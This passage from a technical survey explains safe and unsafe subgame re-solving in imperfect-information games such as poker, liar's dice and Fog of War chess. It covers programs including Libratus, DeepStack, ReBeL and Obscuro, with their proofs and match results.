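where p contains the prior for each entry into the subgame and zeros elsewhere. All the constraints stay the same. After solving with a small ε, one checks whether the solution is still optimal with ε set to zero. If it is, it is a refined equilibrium. If not, one reduces ε and solves again.

In CFR, the opponent's strategy π at each added choice becomes a mixture,

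$$\pi'=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi+\varepsilon\,p,$$

and CFR calculates the regrets there with the same adjustment. The rest of the algorithm doesn't change. A round takes hardly any longer, although CFR may need more rounds to converge. DeepStack had already used the opponent's blueprint range to start its solver, but only in the first round of CFR, so it did not generally converge to a refined equilibrium.

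### Tests on three small games

Kubíček and colleagues compared the methods in Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and liar's dice. In Goofspiel, players secretly bid one numbered card for each prize. The study's version gave each player five cards. In liar's dice, players make rising claims about how many dice show a given face and can challenge claims they doubt. Here each player rolled one four-sided die.

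For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and made 20 more by choosing strategies at random. They re-solved every subgame after a fixed point and measured the exploitability of the combined strategy. They tried each gadget with no prior, with a uniform prior and with a prior taken from the blueprint. The blueprint prior gave every action a weight of at least 0.001, since a blueprint may never take some actions.

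The priors did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, in some cases by more than half compared with ordinary CFR or linear programming. They helped the resolving gadget more than the max-margin one. Unsafe re-solving did well when the blueprint was poor and worse as blueprints improved. This pattern supports the explanation above more directly than the nine poker results do. The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior performed at least as well as unsafe re-solving and kept its safety guarantee.

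Stopping CFR before it fully converged to the refined equilibrium gave a result no worse than using no prior. The change is therefore easy to recommend for a program that already runs the resolving gadget with CFR.

Programs using these methods also played each other in larger versions of the games, Goofspiel with seven cards and liar's dice with two dice per player. They re-solved at each decision and used a learned value function in place of the rest of the game. Scoring each method by its worst match-up gives a rough substitute for exploitability. Unsafe re-solving did well in Goofspiel and poorly in liar's dice, and max-margin solving did the opposite. The resolving gadget with the blueprint prior did consistently well in both.

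Each method played only the other methods in these matches, not an opponent trained to beat it. Kubíček and colleagues did not test the methods in full Texas hold'em or with gifts added to the max-margin gadget, and leave both to future work.

### Is max-margin solving better than the resolving gadget?

Researchers had generally regarded max-margin solving as an improvement on the resolving gadget. It is safe, has a stronger guarantee, and was less exploitable with all nine of Brown and Sandholm's blueprints when both methods used exact blueprint values. Some strong programs still did not rely on it. DeepStack's developers reported that the resolving gadget did better in their early experiments, and Obscuro runs both methods and chooses between them by a rule of thumb.

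The usual explanation was inaccurate values. Brown and Sandholm found that the resolving gadget did far better than max-margin solving when the limits were estimates, and suggested that max-margin solving fits those estimates too closely. Kubíček and colleagues show that max-margin solving can also do worse when every value is exact.

In the example, chance picks one of three states with equal probability, and the players then play matching pennies. The program usually wins 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. But in state 1 it wins 2 if both choose heads, and in state 2 it wins 3 if both choose tails. The program can't distinguish states 2 and 3, and the opponent can't distinguish states 1 and 2. In equilibrium, the program chooses heads every time in state 1 and a quarter of the time in the other two.

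Suppose the blueprint is already right in states 2 and 3 but always chooses tails in state 1. (The paper's text swaps the blueprint's choice in state 1 with the equilibrium one, but its values fit this version.) The blueprint's exploitability is then 2/3. If the opponent knows it is in state 3, it can hold the program to 1/4. The program can raise this to at most 1/2 by choosing heads half the time in states 2 and 3. Max-margin solving maximises the smallest margin, which is the one in state 3 because the program can gain far more at the opponent's other starting set. The program therefore has to abandon play that was already correct. It still improves on the blueprint, but its exploitability can't fall below 1/18.

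The resolving gadget allows both the blueprint and the exact equilibrium, which stays within both limits. With the blueprint prior, it selects the equilibrium because only chance has moved before the subgame, so the assumed range must be right. Unsafe re-solving would find the equilibrium for the same reason. Max-margin solving guards against the opponent's earlier choices, but the opponent had none in this game.

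In the experiments, max-margin solving often beat the resolving gadget when neither had a prior. With priors, the resolving gadget did better in Leduc. This fits the older results and the new explanation that the resolving gadget allows more strategies, good and bad, so it benefits more from a sensible way to choose among them. It can also do worse than max-margin solving when the prior is poor, as in Coin Toss.

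### Strategies that neither gadget can find

With the program's play before the subgame fixed, its *optimal continuation strategy* is the one that does best in the full game against an opponent who can change its play everywhere:

$$\hat\sigma\in\arg\max_{\sigma'}\;\min_{\tau}\;u(\sigma',\tau).$$

Here u is the program's payoff, τ is the opponent's strategy for the whole game, and σ′ may differ from the blueprint only inside the subgame. Kubíček and colleagues use the always-rock blueprint to prove that the resolving and max-margin gadgets can both exclude every optimal continuation strategy. The optimal continuation plays each action a third of the time. This breaks the limit on scissors, even though an opponent facing the blueprint could win every game with paper and so had no reason to choose scissors. Each gadget has only one solution here, so using a prior to choose among solutions would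 not change the result.

The program could find the optimal continuation by solving the whole game with its earlier play fixed, but that loses most of the benefit of working on only a subgame. A construction called the *full gadget* instead keeps the path to the subgame and uses a learned value function for everything that branches off that path. The gadget grows in proportion to the length of the game, and the value function is hard to train.

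## What must a program carry forward when it re-solves at every move?

So far, the program has re-solved only once. In a poker hand, it may need to re-solve after every bet and every new card. In *nested re-solving*, each solution replaces the original blueprint as the blueprint for the next one. Theorem 1 then applies at every step, so exploitability never rises if the solutions are exact. For this to work, the program must carry forward its own range and the opponent's values from its previous solution, and use those values as the new limits.

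Šustr and colleagues' heads-or-tails game shows what goes wrong when the values come from another source. The program has to balance its choices across two situations, and the opponent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose that in its latest solution the program names heads in the first situation and tails in the second, which is an equilibrium strategy. In the first situation, this solution is worth 1 to an opponent who chose heads and −1 to one who chose tails. With these values as limits, the program must name heads there again, so its strategy stays balanced.

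Now suppose the program takes the limits for the first situation from an older blueprint that named each side half the time. Both limits are then 0, so it names heads half the time in the first situation and still never in the second. Each strategy was an equilibrium, but this combination of the two is not, because an opponent who always chooses tails wins 0.50 per game on average.

An outdated range does similar damage. In the equilibrium of Kuhn's game, after the opponent passes, the program bets every King, one Jack in three and no Queens. Calling this bet with the Queen is worth −1 to the opponent, but it would be worth 0 against an older strategy that bet every hand. A program that re-solved with the older range would therefore solve a different game from the one it is playing.

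### Bets that the blueprint does not contain

The blueprint for a no-limit game includes only a few bet sizes. Earlier programs handled other bets by *action translation*, which means they rounded the bet to a size in the blueprint and responded to the rounded bet. Brown and Sandholm instead build a subgame that starts immediately after the actual bet, solve it and add the solution to the blueprint. If the opponent later makes another bet that isn't in the blueprint, the program repeats the process.

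The limits are hard to find because the blueprint has no reply to the new bet and so gives no value for making it. The program could round the bet and calculate a best response to its own rounded play, but this would be slow and would start from a very exploitable strategy. Brown and Sandholm instead use the value of the opponent's best action within the abstraction. The program then looks for a reply that leaves the opponent no better off for having made the new bet. Because this value is an estimate, the strict guarantee no longer holds, but they found that the estimate is usually close if the abstraction includes a few near-optimal actions.

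When the opponent makes a bet that the blueprint never makes, unsafe re-solving has to start one decision earlier, because it needs the opponent's range and Bayes' rule gives none after such a bet. The program adds the new bet to the opponent's options and solves everything that could follow any of them. Brown and Sandholm call this the *expensive* method. If the new bet is the first action of the hand, the program has to solve the whole game again.

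The tests used a version of flop hold'em with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. The program's abstraction lacked the 0.75-pot bet, but the opponent could use it repeatedly. Neither side merged any hands, so the missing bet was the only flaw in the abstraction. The re-solving methods with limits all used estimated values.

| Response to the unfamiliar bet | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Rounding to a known bet | 1,465 |
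| Resolving gadget | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin, expensive method | 149.2 |
| Unsafe, expensive method | 148.3 |
| Max-margin | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 119.1 |

The rounding rule chose randomly between the two neighbouring bet sizes, with probabilities that made it the least exploitable rule known at the time. It still lost almost twice as much as a player who folds every hand. This evidence clearly favours re-solving over rounding, but the differences among the re-solving methods are much smaller and were measured in only one game with one missing bet.

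Moravčík and colleagues found the same weakness in full Texas hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. They computed a strategy that merged no hands but included only pot-sized and all-in bets. The technique they used to look for weaknesses made no profit when limited to those sizes. When it could choose among 56 sizes on the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/h.

### Libratus

Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's 2017 program, combined a blueprint with nested re-solving. The blueprint was a solution to an abstraction of the game, computed in advance with a form of CFR that samples parts of the tree and skips actions with very negative regret. Libratus took its moves from the blueprint for the first two betting rounds. When a hand reached the third round, Libratus re-solved the rest of the game, and it did so again after every later bet by the opponent. From the third round on, it no longer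 had to merge hands or round bets.

Libratus could not re-solve in the first two rounds because its subgames always ran to the end of the game, and subgames that began that early were too large. Its blueprint therefore had to be detailed in those rounds. Brown and colleagues reported in 2018 that computing the blueprint took millions of core hours and terabytes of memory.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. The professionals split $200,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb/h, with a 95% margin of error of 77, and became the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em. The match was a harder test than a short one because the players had more time to look for a weakness, but it could not measure exploitability.

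### DeepStack and continual re-solving

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues developed independently at about the same time, had no blueprint. It re-solved at every decision, starting with the first bet, chose one action from the solution and discarded the rest of the strategy. Between decisions it kept only its own range and a list of the opponent's counterfactual values, one for each hand the opponent could hold. Moravčík and colleagues call this *continual re-solving*.

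At the start of a hand, every private hand in the range is equally likely, and an initial solution supplies the opponent's value for each hand it could be dealt. DeepStack then updates the range and the values as follows:

- After its own action, it takes the opponent's values for that action from the solution it has just computed, and updates its range by Bayes' rule.
- After a chance event, such as a new shared card, it takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution, and removes from its range any hands that the card makes impossible.
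- After an action by the opponent, it changes nothing.

Suppose a program of this kind played Kuhn's game and bet after the opponent passed. Its range would change from equal thirds to one quarter Jack and three quarters King. The opponent's values after the bet would be −1 with the Jack, −1 with the Queen and 2 with the King. If the game had another betting round, the program could start that round from this range, these values, the public cards and the pot.

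The rule for the opponent's actions is safe because the old values already allow for the opponent's best action. Suppose the opponent has a hand that could get 3 by calling or 1 by raising. The hand's value before the opponent acts is 3, and DeepStack keeps 3 as the limit even after a raise. Raising can then be worth up to 3, but the opponent could have had 3 anyway by calling. The program uses the whole gift of 2 and doesn't have to divide it between calling and raising, because the opponent can take only one of them. If chance later leads to several subgames, their limits all come from one solution, in which the solver has already divided the gift.

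Because of this rule, DeepStack never had to round an opponent's bet and didn't need a value for its exact size. It also didn't need the opponent's range, since the resolving gadget lets the opponent choose which hands to bring into the subgame.

In practice, DeepStack used an estimate of the opponent's range to speed up its first solution in each betting round. If the opponent had already acted in that round, the estimate only changed how often each hand was dealt in the gadget, which left the guarantee intact. If DeepStack acted first, nine times out of ten the gadget forced the opponent to enter the subgame with a hand drawn from the estimated range. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds in this second case if the estimate is wrong.

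### Estimating what lies beyond a depth limit

No program could solve no-limit hold'em from the first bet to the end of the game during play, so in the first two betting rounds DeepStack looked ahead only to the end of the current round. Chess programs also stop at a depth limit and estimate the position's value instead of searching further. With hidden information, a position has no single value to estimate. Its value depends on how the players continue, and their best continuation depends on their ranges, which the strategy before the limit determines. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as the complicating factor in depth-limited search.

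In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, scissors doubles the stakes. A program that chooses first, in secret, and looks only one move ahead finds an equilibrium value of 0 for every action, so it can't work out from those values how to mix the actions. The values are correct only if the opponent never adapts to what the program does.

DeepStack solved this by including the ranges in the description of the position. Its neural network took the public cards, the pot size and both players' ranges, and estimated the counterfactual value of every hand each player could hold. CFR changes the strategies on every iteration, which changes the ranges at the depth limit, so DeepStack had to run the network again each time.

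To train the network for positions after the fourth shared card, Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million situations with random pots, cards and ranges, and solved each one approximately. This took more than 175 core-years. They trained another network for positions after the first three shared cards, using a million situations that they solved with the help of the first network.

DeepStack looked only four actions ahead, which reduced the game from about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. It also considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, which left about 10⁷. A single graphics card could solve a game of this size in under five seconds.

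The network's inputs grouped hands into 1,000 buckets, so it didn't distinguish every hand. Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018), in *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, call this an implicit abstraction, even though DeepStack never merged hands when choosing an action. They trained similar networks on 240,000 solved situations and tested them on another 60,000. Representing all 1,326 two-card hands separately cut the test error from 0.0297 to 0.0143. We can't infer from this how much less exploitable DeepStack would have been.

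### How errors accumulate

Moravčík and colleagues proved a bound on exploitability after repeated re-solving. Suppose that the network's errors, added up over the opponent's hands, never exceed ε, and that every solution uses T iterations of CFR. After d re-solving steps, the exploitability is at most

$$(d+1)\frac{k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon,$$

where k and j depend on the game and on how the program divides it. The initial solution contributes k/√T + jε. Each later step adds another k/√T because the solver stops early, and up to 2jε because both the inherited limits and the network's new estimates can be wrong. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and falls to zero as the network improves and the solver runs longer.

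This theorem supports DeepStack's design, but it doesn't bound the exploitability of the program that played poker, which did not meet the theorem's conditions. Moravčík and colleagues say that considering only a few bet sizes makes the theorem inapplicable. DeepStack also took the opponent's values from the two strategies it had computed against each other, instead of using the best-response values the theorem requires. In tests on smaller games, this change generally made the resulting strategies less exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that each inexact solution gives the opponent slightly too much, and that limits that are slightly too low compensate for this.

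### DeepStack's results

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. It won by 492 ± 220 mbb/h, or 486 ± 40 after a statistical adjustment for luck. Eleven players completed the 3,000 hands the organisers asked for. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and led the other by 70 ± 119. It won by more than Libratus did, but its opponents were not specialists in the two-player game, so these margins don't show which program is stronger.

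Moravčík and colleagues also looked for weaknesses with *local best response*, which had found them in the four abstraction-based programs. This technique uses full access to a program's strategy to work out the program's range. It then picks the most profitable action from a fixed list, assuming that nobody will bet again.

It lost to DeepStack with all four lists tested, by between 383 and 775 mbb/h. A true best response could not lose so heavily, so the technique must have played badly against DeepStack. The result is good evidence that DeepStack lacked the gross weaknesses of earlier programs, but it does not set an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability.

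### Letting the opponent choose a continuation

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed another way to stop at a depth limit. When the search reaches the limit, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the game, and the position's value depends on this choice. The opponent must make the same choice at all positions it can't tell apart. The program's own strategy beyond the limit is fixed, usually by the blueprint.

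In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, if the opponent can choose between "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" at the depth limit, the program has to solve the full game and finds the correct mixture. If the only choices are rock and paper, the program does best by playing paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%. It expects to win 0.40 points a game, but a real opponent can play scissors and win 1.60. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) makes the general point that giving the opponent these choices keeps the program from being too optimistic about what happens beyond the limit.

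Brown and colleagues proved that the method finds part of an equilibrium strategy if three conditions hold. The program must have played an equilibrium strategy so far. It must have the opponent's best-response values at the start of the subgame, which serve as limits. It must also have the value of every position at the depth limit for each of the opponent's deterministic strategies, assuming that the program continues with its equilibrium strategy.

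No program could store values for every strategy the opponent might play beyond the depth limit, but fewer than ten of these continuations worked well in poker. The opponent chooses a continuation separately at each information set, so ten continuations at each of 100 information sets allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. A program can produce continuations by altering the blueprint, for example by multiplying the probability of folding by ten. It can also solve the game up to the depth limit, find the opponent's best response to the result, add that response to the list and repeat.

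In flop hold'em, one experiment measured exploitability after an opening bet of 0.75 times the pot, which the abstraction did not include. With only one continuation, depth-limited solving was more exploitable than rounding the bet to a size in the abstraction. With 16 continuations, it did nearly as well as if the abstraction had included the bet from the start. The depth-limited subgames were about 10,000 times smaller than those that ran to the end of the game.

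They then built Modicum, a program for full no-limit hold'em. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer competition. Modicum ran on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and took about 20 seconds to play a hand. The table gives its results in mbb/h, with 95% margins of error, against Baby Tartanian8 and the 2018 winner, Slumbot.

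| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| One value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Both opponents played entirely from precomputed tables, so they could not adapt to exploit a weakness. Pluribus, a program for six players, later used the same method.

At the depth limit, Modicum needed values for each position only once per solution, and a network that predicted them took 34 numbers as input. DeepStack had to update its estimates on every iteration, and a network that includes both ranges in hold'em needs more than 2,000 inputs unless it groups hands. But Modicum's method needs a blueprint already close to equilibrium, while a network like DeepStack's learns values for any pair of ranges.

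### ReBeL and the random iteration

ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, also included the players' ranges in the description of a position. They explain the idea with an imaginary card game in which neither player sees any cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and a referee who sees the real card picks an action at the rates announced for that card. Everyone can then update both ranges by Bayes' rule, and neither player knows anything the other doesn't. If both players' strategies are common knowledge, this game is strategically the same as the original. A public state together with both ranges is called a *public belief state*, and in a two-player zero-sum game it has a single value.

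ReBeL learned these values by playing against itself. It solved a subgame up to a depth limit, used the result to train its network, moved to one of the positions at the limit and repeated the process from there. DeepStack had learned from random situations, and making those situations realistic enough took hand-designed features and expert knowledge. When Brown and colleagues trained a network on random ranges without such help, it learned nothing useful.

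ReBeL controlled both sides during training, so it had both players' ranges. In a real game, it had no access to the opponent's strategy. Re-solving would be unsafe if it assumed the opponent was playing the average strategy its solver had found. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a tiny error in the estimated proportions of the opponent's moves could make it play paper every time.

ReBeL instead picked a solver iteration at random, assumed both players followed their strategies from that iteration, and started the next subgame from the resulting ranges. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the opponent's strategy changes from one iteration to the next. When it favours rock, the program's best reply is paper, and when it favours paper, the best reply may be scissors. CFR keeps adjusting the opponent's strategy until no single choice would have done much better against all these replies, so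 their average is close to an equilibrium strategy. An opponent who knows the algorithm but not which iteration it picked can exploit only that average.

ReBeL could therefore play safely without a gadget game or limits on the opponent's values. It still had to carry forward both players' ranges, and they had to come from the same randomly chosen iteration. Brown and colleagues proved that this method plays an equilibrium strategy to within an error of

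$$C_1\,\delta+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where δ is the largest error in the network's values and C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. (The theorem as printed also multiplies the second term by δ. That would make a single iteration enough if the network were perfect, and the proof supports only the form given here.)

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had played Libratus, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h) over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. It also beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/h and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/h. In a smaller game that starts at the third betting round, its strategy was about as exploitable as one computed with 125 iterations of CFR on that whole game. Strong poker programs typically used between 100 and 1,000 iterations.

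ReBeL's results in full hold'em came from a faster variant of the solver used in the proof, and Brown and colleagues left open whether that variant was sound. When they trained ReBeL with the standard solver, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 mbb/h. As with DeepStack, the version that performed better was therefore not the one with the proof.

*Student of Games* (2021) extended the combination of search and self-play to games with and without hidden information. A single algorithm played strong chess and Go, beat the strongest openly available program at heads-up no-limit hold'em, and beat the best existing program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a hidden fugitive. The algorithm provably converges to perfect play as computing power and network capacity increase.

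### What "sound" means for a program that computes as it plays

Exploitability is a property of a fixed strategy. A program that re-solves during play can keep information from one game to the next. If it does, no fixed strategy describes its play. Šustr and colleagues therefore define soundness by results, calling a program *ε-sound* if, against any opponent and over any number of games, its expected average result is at least as good as that of a fixed strategy within ε of equilibrium.

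This is hard to check directly, so the paper also defines three kinds of consistency with an equilibrium. A program is *locally consistent* if each decision, taken separately, agrees with some equilibrium. It is *globally consistent* if, after any series of games, a single equilibrium agrees with every decision the program made in those games. It is *strongly globally consistent* if one equilibrium, fixed in advance, agrees with every decision the program would ever make.

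Strong global consistency makes a program sound. Global consistency guarantees only that the average result approaches the value of the game. If u* is that value, |S| is the number of the program's information sets and Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, the average over k games is at least

$$u^*-\varepsilon-\frac{|S|\,\Delta}{k}.$$

The algorithm that always names heads in its first game, and tails in the other situation from then on, is globally consistent. An opponent can guarantee a win in the first game but gains nothing on average afterwards. Over 100 games, the algorithm therefore loses at most 0.01 per game on average, which is within the bound of 0.04. If a globally consistent program keeps no information between games, it is also strongly globally consistent.

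Local consistency guarantees nothing in games with hidden information, whereas in games such as chess it is enough for the program's decisions to agree with an equilibrium that is also optimal from every position onwards.

An algorithm called Online Outcome Sampling had this problem. Its creators had described it as consistent because it approaches an equilibrium as its search time increases. It runs a sampling version of CFR on the whole game but takes more samples near the current decision, so searches from different points in the game may approach different equilibria.

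Šustr and colleagues tested it on their heads-or-tails game. Each search gave a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy formed by combining the decisions the algorithm would actually play had an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million iterations. This figure is partly so large because they chose starting values that made the searches likely to disagree. Still, the test confirms that more search time may not solve the problem.

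They name DeepStack and Libratus as standard examples of strong global consistency because, they argue, safe re-solving always follows a single equilibrium, even if nobody knows which one. They say the same of ReBeL. But Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every earlier search-based program for games with hidden information, including DeepStack and Libratus, had used unsafe search at least in part. DeepStack's forced entry with an estimated range is an example. The classification therefore fits the idealised algorithms better than the programs that played the matches.

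## Can re-solving be safe when the subgame is too large to write down?

The safety proofs for gadget games assume that the program can list every information set from which the opponent might enter the subgame. In two-player hold'em this is easy, because each player holds one of 1,326 hands and a public state contains at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands. Stratego is a board game in which each side hides the identities of its 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The program from that paper has beaten the best human player at Stratego, and another program has beaten the best human player at a chess variant with hidden pieces. Both programs search during play, but there is no proof for either that searching doesn't make it more exploitable.

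### Why gadget games suit poker

Fog of War chess is a chess variant in which each player sees only the squares their own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the opponent's king. To estimate how much can be hidden, Zhang and Sandholm imagine that both sides push all eight pawns until they block each other, then rearrange their other pieces on the 24 squares behind. Each side has about 2 × 10⁹ such arrangements, so a single information set can be that large. An observer who sees neither side's pieces has to consider 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Real games rarely get near these numbers, because both players try to gather information.

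It is also hard to work out which positions belong to the subgame. A subgame that contains a position must also contain every position that some player can't tell apart from it, then every position that some player can't tell apart from those, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each after two moves by each side, that look unrelated. A chain of nine such links connects them, so a program that re-solves from one must include the other. Solving the whole subgame built this way is called *common-knowledge* subgame solving.

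Kubíček and colleagues point out that the resolving gadget adds a decision for each of the opponent's starting information sets. The max-margin gadget adds a single decision with an option for each set. Either way, the program needs a limit for every set. ReBeL avoids the limits but needs both players' full ranges. In a game where the only public information is how much time has passed, these ranges cover every position that could have arisen by then.

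### Keeping only nearby positions

In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm proposed following the chain of what each player might think possible for only a few steps. The *order-2* set contains the program's current information set, *I*, and every position that the opponent might think possible if the true position is in *I*. The order-3 set adds what the program might then think possible, and so on. Their method, *knowledge-limited subgame solving*, re-optimises the program's play only within a chosen order. In the simplest version, 1-KLSS, the program changes its play only from *I* onwards and keeps the blueprint everywhere else. Positions outside the order-2 set can't affect the result, so the program drops them. Positions in the order-2 set but outside *I* matter only through fixed payoffs, because the program's play there is fixed.

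Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 100, and the two players then play a coin-matching game whose payoffs depend on it. The program can't tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on, while the opponent can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. These pairs overlap, so a common-knowledge subgame contains all 100 numbers. If the program observes that the number is 50 or 51, 1-KLSS keeps 50 and 51, and uses 49 and 52 only to calculate fixed payoffs.

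This is unsafe if the program does it separately at every information set. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, chance again picks a number from 1 to 100, but now the program sees it exactly and the opponent doesn't see it at all. Both then choose heads or tails, and the opponent wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. The blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so an opponent who always chooses heads wins 0.04 per game on average.

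When the program re-solves after seeing 17, for example, it assumes that it will still choose heads 52% of the time for the other 99 numbers. Its best strategy on 17 is then to choose tails every time, which lowers its overall rate of heads to 51.48%. But it makes the same calculation for every number, so it always chooses tails and loses every game to an opponent who also always chooses tails. The program tries to correct the whole error in each re-solve, much as a program can use the same gift in several subgames.

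### Restoring a guarantee

Zhang and Sandholm prove three results that recover some safety. Under the first, the program must permanently store each solution in its blueprint but wait until a later game to use it. Its exploitability then never rises, because each re-solve takes the earlier corrections into account. In the example, the first three updates would each make the program always choose tails on one number, and the fourth would bring its overall rate of heads to exactly 50%. The program can't use a solution in the game that prompted it, because which information set it re-solves would then depend on how that game went. Storing every solution is practical only if play keeps returning to a fairly small part of the game.

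The second result lets the program use its solutions immediately, but only at some information sets. It must choose these sets in advance, and no two of them can be linked, meaning that they contain positions the opponent can't tell apart. If the information sets can be coloured with c colours so that no two linked sets share a colour, the program can pick a colour at random and safely re-solve at the sets of that colour, which gives each set a probability of 1/c. In the first example, the links form a chain, so two colours are enough and the program can re-solve half the time. In the second, the opponent can't tell any of the 100 numbers apart, so the program can re-solve only 1% of the time.

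The third result applies when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. Running 1-KLSS everywhere then produces what Zhang and Sandholm call an *affine equilibrium*, a weighted combination of equilibrium strategies in which the weights add up to 1 but some can be negative. No equilibrium strategy can beat it, so an opponent can exploit it only by playing a strategy that is itself exploitable. This is weaker than ordinary safety, because even "always rock" doesn't lose to an equilibrium opponent, though other opponents can exploit it. The result also doesn't extend well to approximate equilibria. In the second example, the blueprint was close to equilibrium, and re-solving made it as exploitable as possible.

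Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games*, developed a version of 1-KLSS and proved it safe. According to Zhang and Sandholm, this version requires the new strategy to do at least as well as the blueprint against every opponent strategy, which keeps the new strategy close to the blueprint and leaves little room to improve a bad blueprint. Liu and colleagues also report that a variant for larger games significantly improved play in two-player Mahjong, which is too large for common-knowledge methods.

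In practice, plain 1-KLSS has done better than its worst case suggests. In 2021, Zhang and Sandholm tested it on ten small games and variants, using blueprints weakened by forcing them to play every action some of the time. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, exploitability fell in nine cases, including from 0.181 to 0.125 in liar's dice and from 0.0207 to 0.0191 in Leduc hold'em. It rose only in the 100-number chain game, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. The test was reasonably demanding because the weakened blueprints made the same kind of mistake everywhere, which is what makes 1-KLSS fail in the counterexample. But it covered only games small enough to compute exploitability exactly.

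### Obscuro

Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen. Before each move, it samples a few hundred of these and adds them to what remains of its previous search tree. It then runs a variant of CFR on the tree while expanding the most relevant branches. Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree. If a sampled position is new to the tree, Obscuro assumes the opponent there knows where all the pieces are.

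Obscuro uses an *unfrozen* variant of knowledge-limited solving. It keeps the whole order-2 set, treats it as the complete subgame, and re-optimises its own play throughout, including at positions that its own information rules out. These positions matter for bluffing because what the opponent can infer depends on what the program would have done had its pieces been elsewhere. The 2021 program could look only for short bluffs, since such positions dropped out of its tree once play passed the search horizon. Obscuro scored 58.0% in a 1,000-game match against a version of itself that froze its play at these positions.

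Obscuro chooses a gadget based on whether it can currently meet all the limits. If it can, the opponent in the resolving gadget always stops, and Obscuro switches to max-margin solving to look for further improvement. If it can't, it uses the resolving gadget, because max-margin solving would optimize only for the worst case. The two gadgets share one tree, so Obscuro can switch several times while considering a move.

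Zhang and Sandholm switched off four of Obscuro's new techniques one at a time and found that a limit on randomising made the most difference. Obscuro never mixes more than three moves, and if it can't meet all the limits, it plays its top choice every time. It scored 70.2% against a version without these restrictions. Some randomness is still essential, because an opponent who could predict every move would in effect be playing ordinary chess with full information.

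| Opponent | Obscuro's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Top-ranked human player, rated 2318 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The match against the top-ranked player lasted 20 games over two days, with a night in between to study the first ten. The result is strong evidence that Obscuro plays better than people do, but so few games give an opponent little chance to find a systematic weakness.

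Obscuro gives up safety in several ways. Its unfrozen method has no worst-case guarantee. Its limits and gifts come from current strategies instead of best responses, and its position values come from an engine that assumes nothing is hidden. It plays the strategy from the last round of its solver, although only the average strategy is proven to converge. More fundamentally, safety compares two strategies for the whole game, and Obscuro has neither, because it has no blueprint and keeps only its search from the previous move. Zhang and Sandholm prove that the way it expands its tree would eventually find an equilibrium if it could search the entire game for an unlimited time.

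### Taking one learning step

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, avoid subgames altogether. Many learning algorithms improve a strategy in small steps, each of which changes it at every information set. A program can instead compute the change only at the information set it has reached, and use the result to choose its action. If its action probabilities there always match those the learning algorithm would have after its next step, the two are *update equivalent*.

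To estimate this step, the program samples hidden positions that fit what it has seen, assuming that both sides have followed the blueprint. From each sample, it tries every legal action and plays on using the blueprint, which gives an average value q(a) for each action a. For games between opponents, Sokota and colleagues use a step called *magnetic mirror descent*. If π is the blueprint's strategy at this information set, the new strategy is the p that maximises

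$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a)\;-\;\frac1\lambda\,\text{KL}(p,\pi)\;-\;\alpha\,\text{KL}(p,\rho).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first penalty keeps the new strategy near the blueprint, with a larger λ allowing a larger step. The second pulls it towards a fixed reference strategy ρ, such as choosing at random, which stops the learning from cycling through strategies as it otherwise tends to in games like rock-paper-scissors. The program uses all its computation on the decision it actually faces, so the amount of hidden information matters much less.

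A small step limits the damage from a false belief but does not prevent it. In Coin Toss, the poor blueprint leads to a 60% belief in heads, and fully solving the subgame raises exploitability from 0.50 to 0.75. With λ = 1 and no second penalty, one step gives 67% heads, 23% tails and 10% forfeits, and exploitability rises only to 0.52. With λ = 5, it rises to 0.69.

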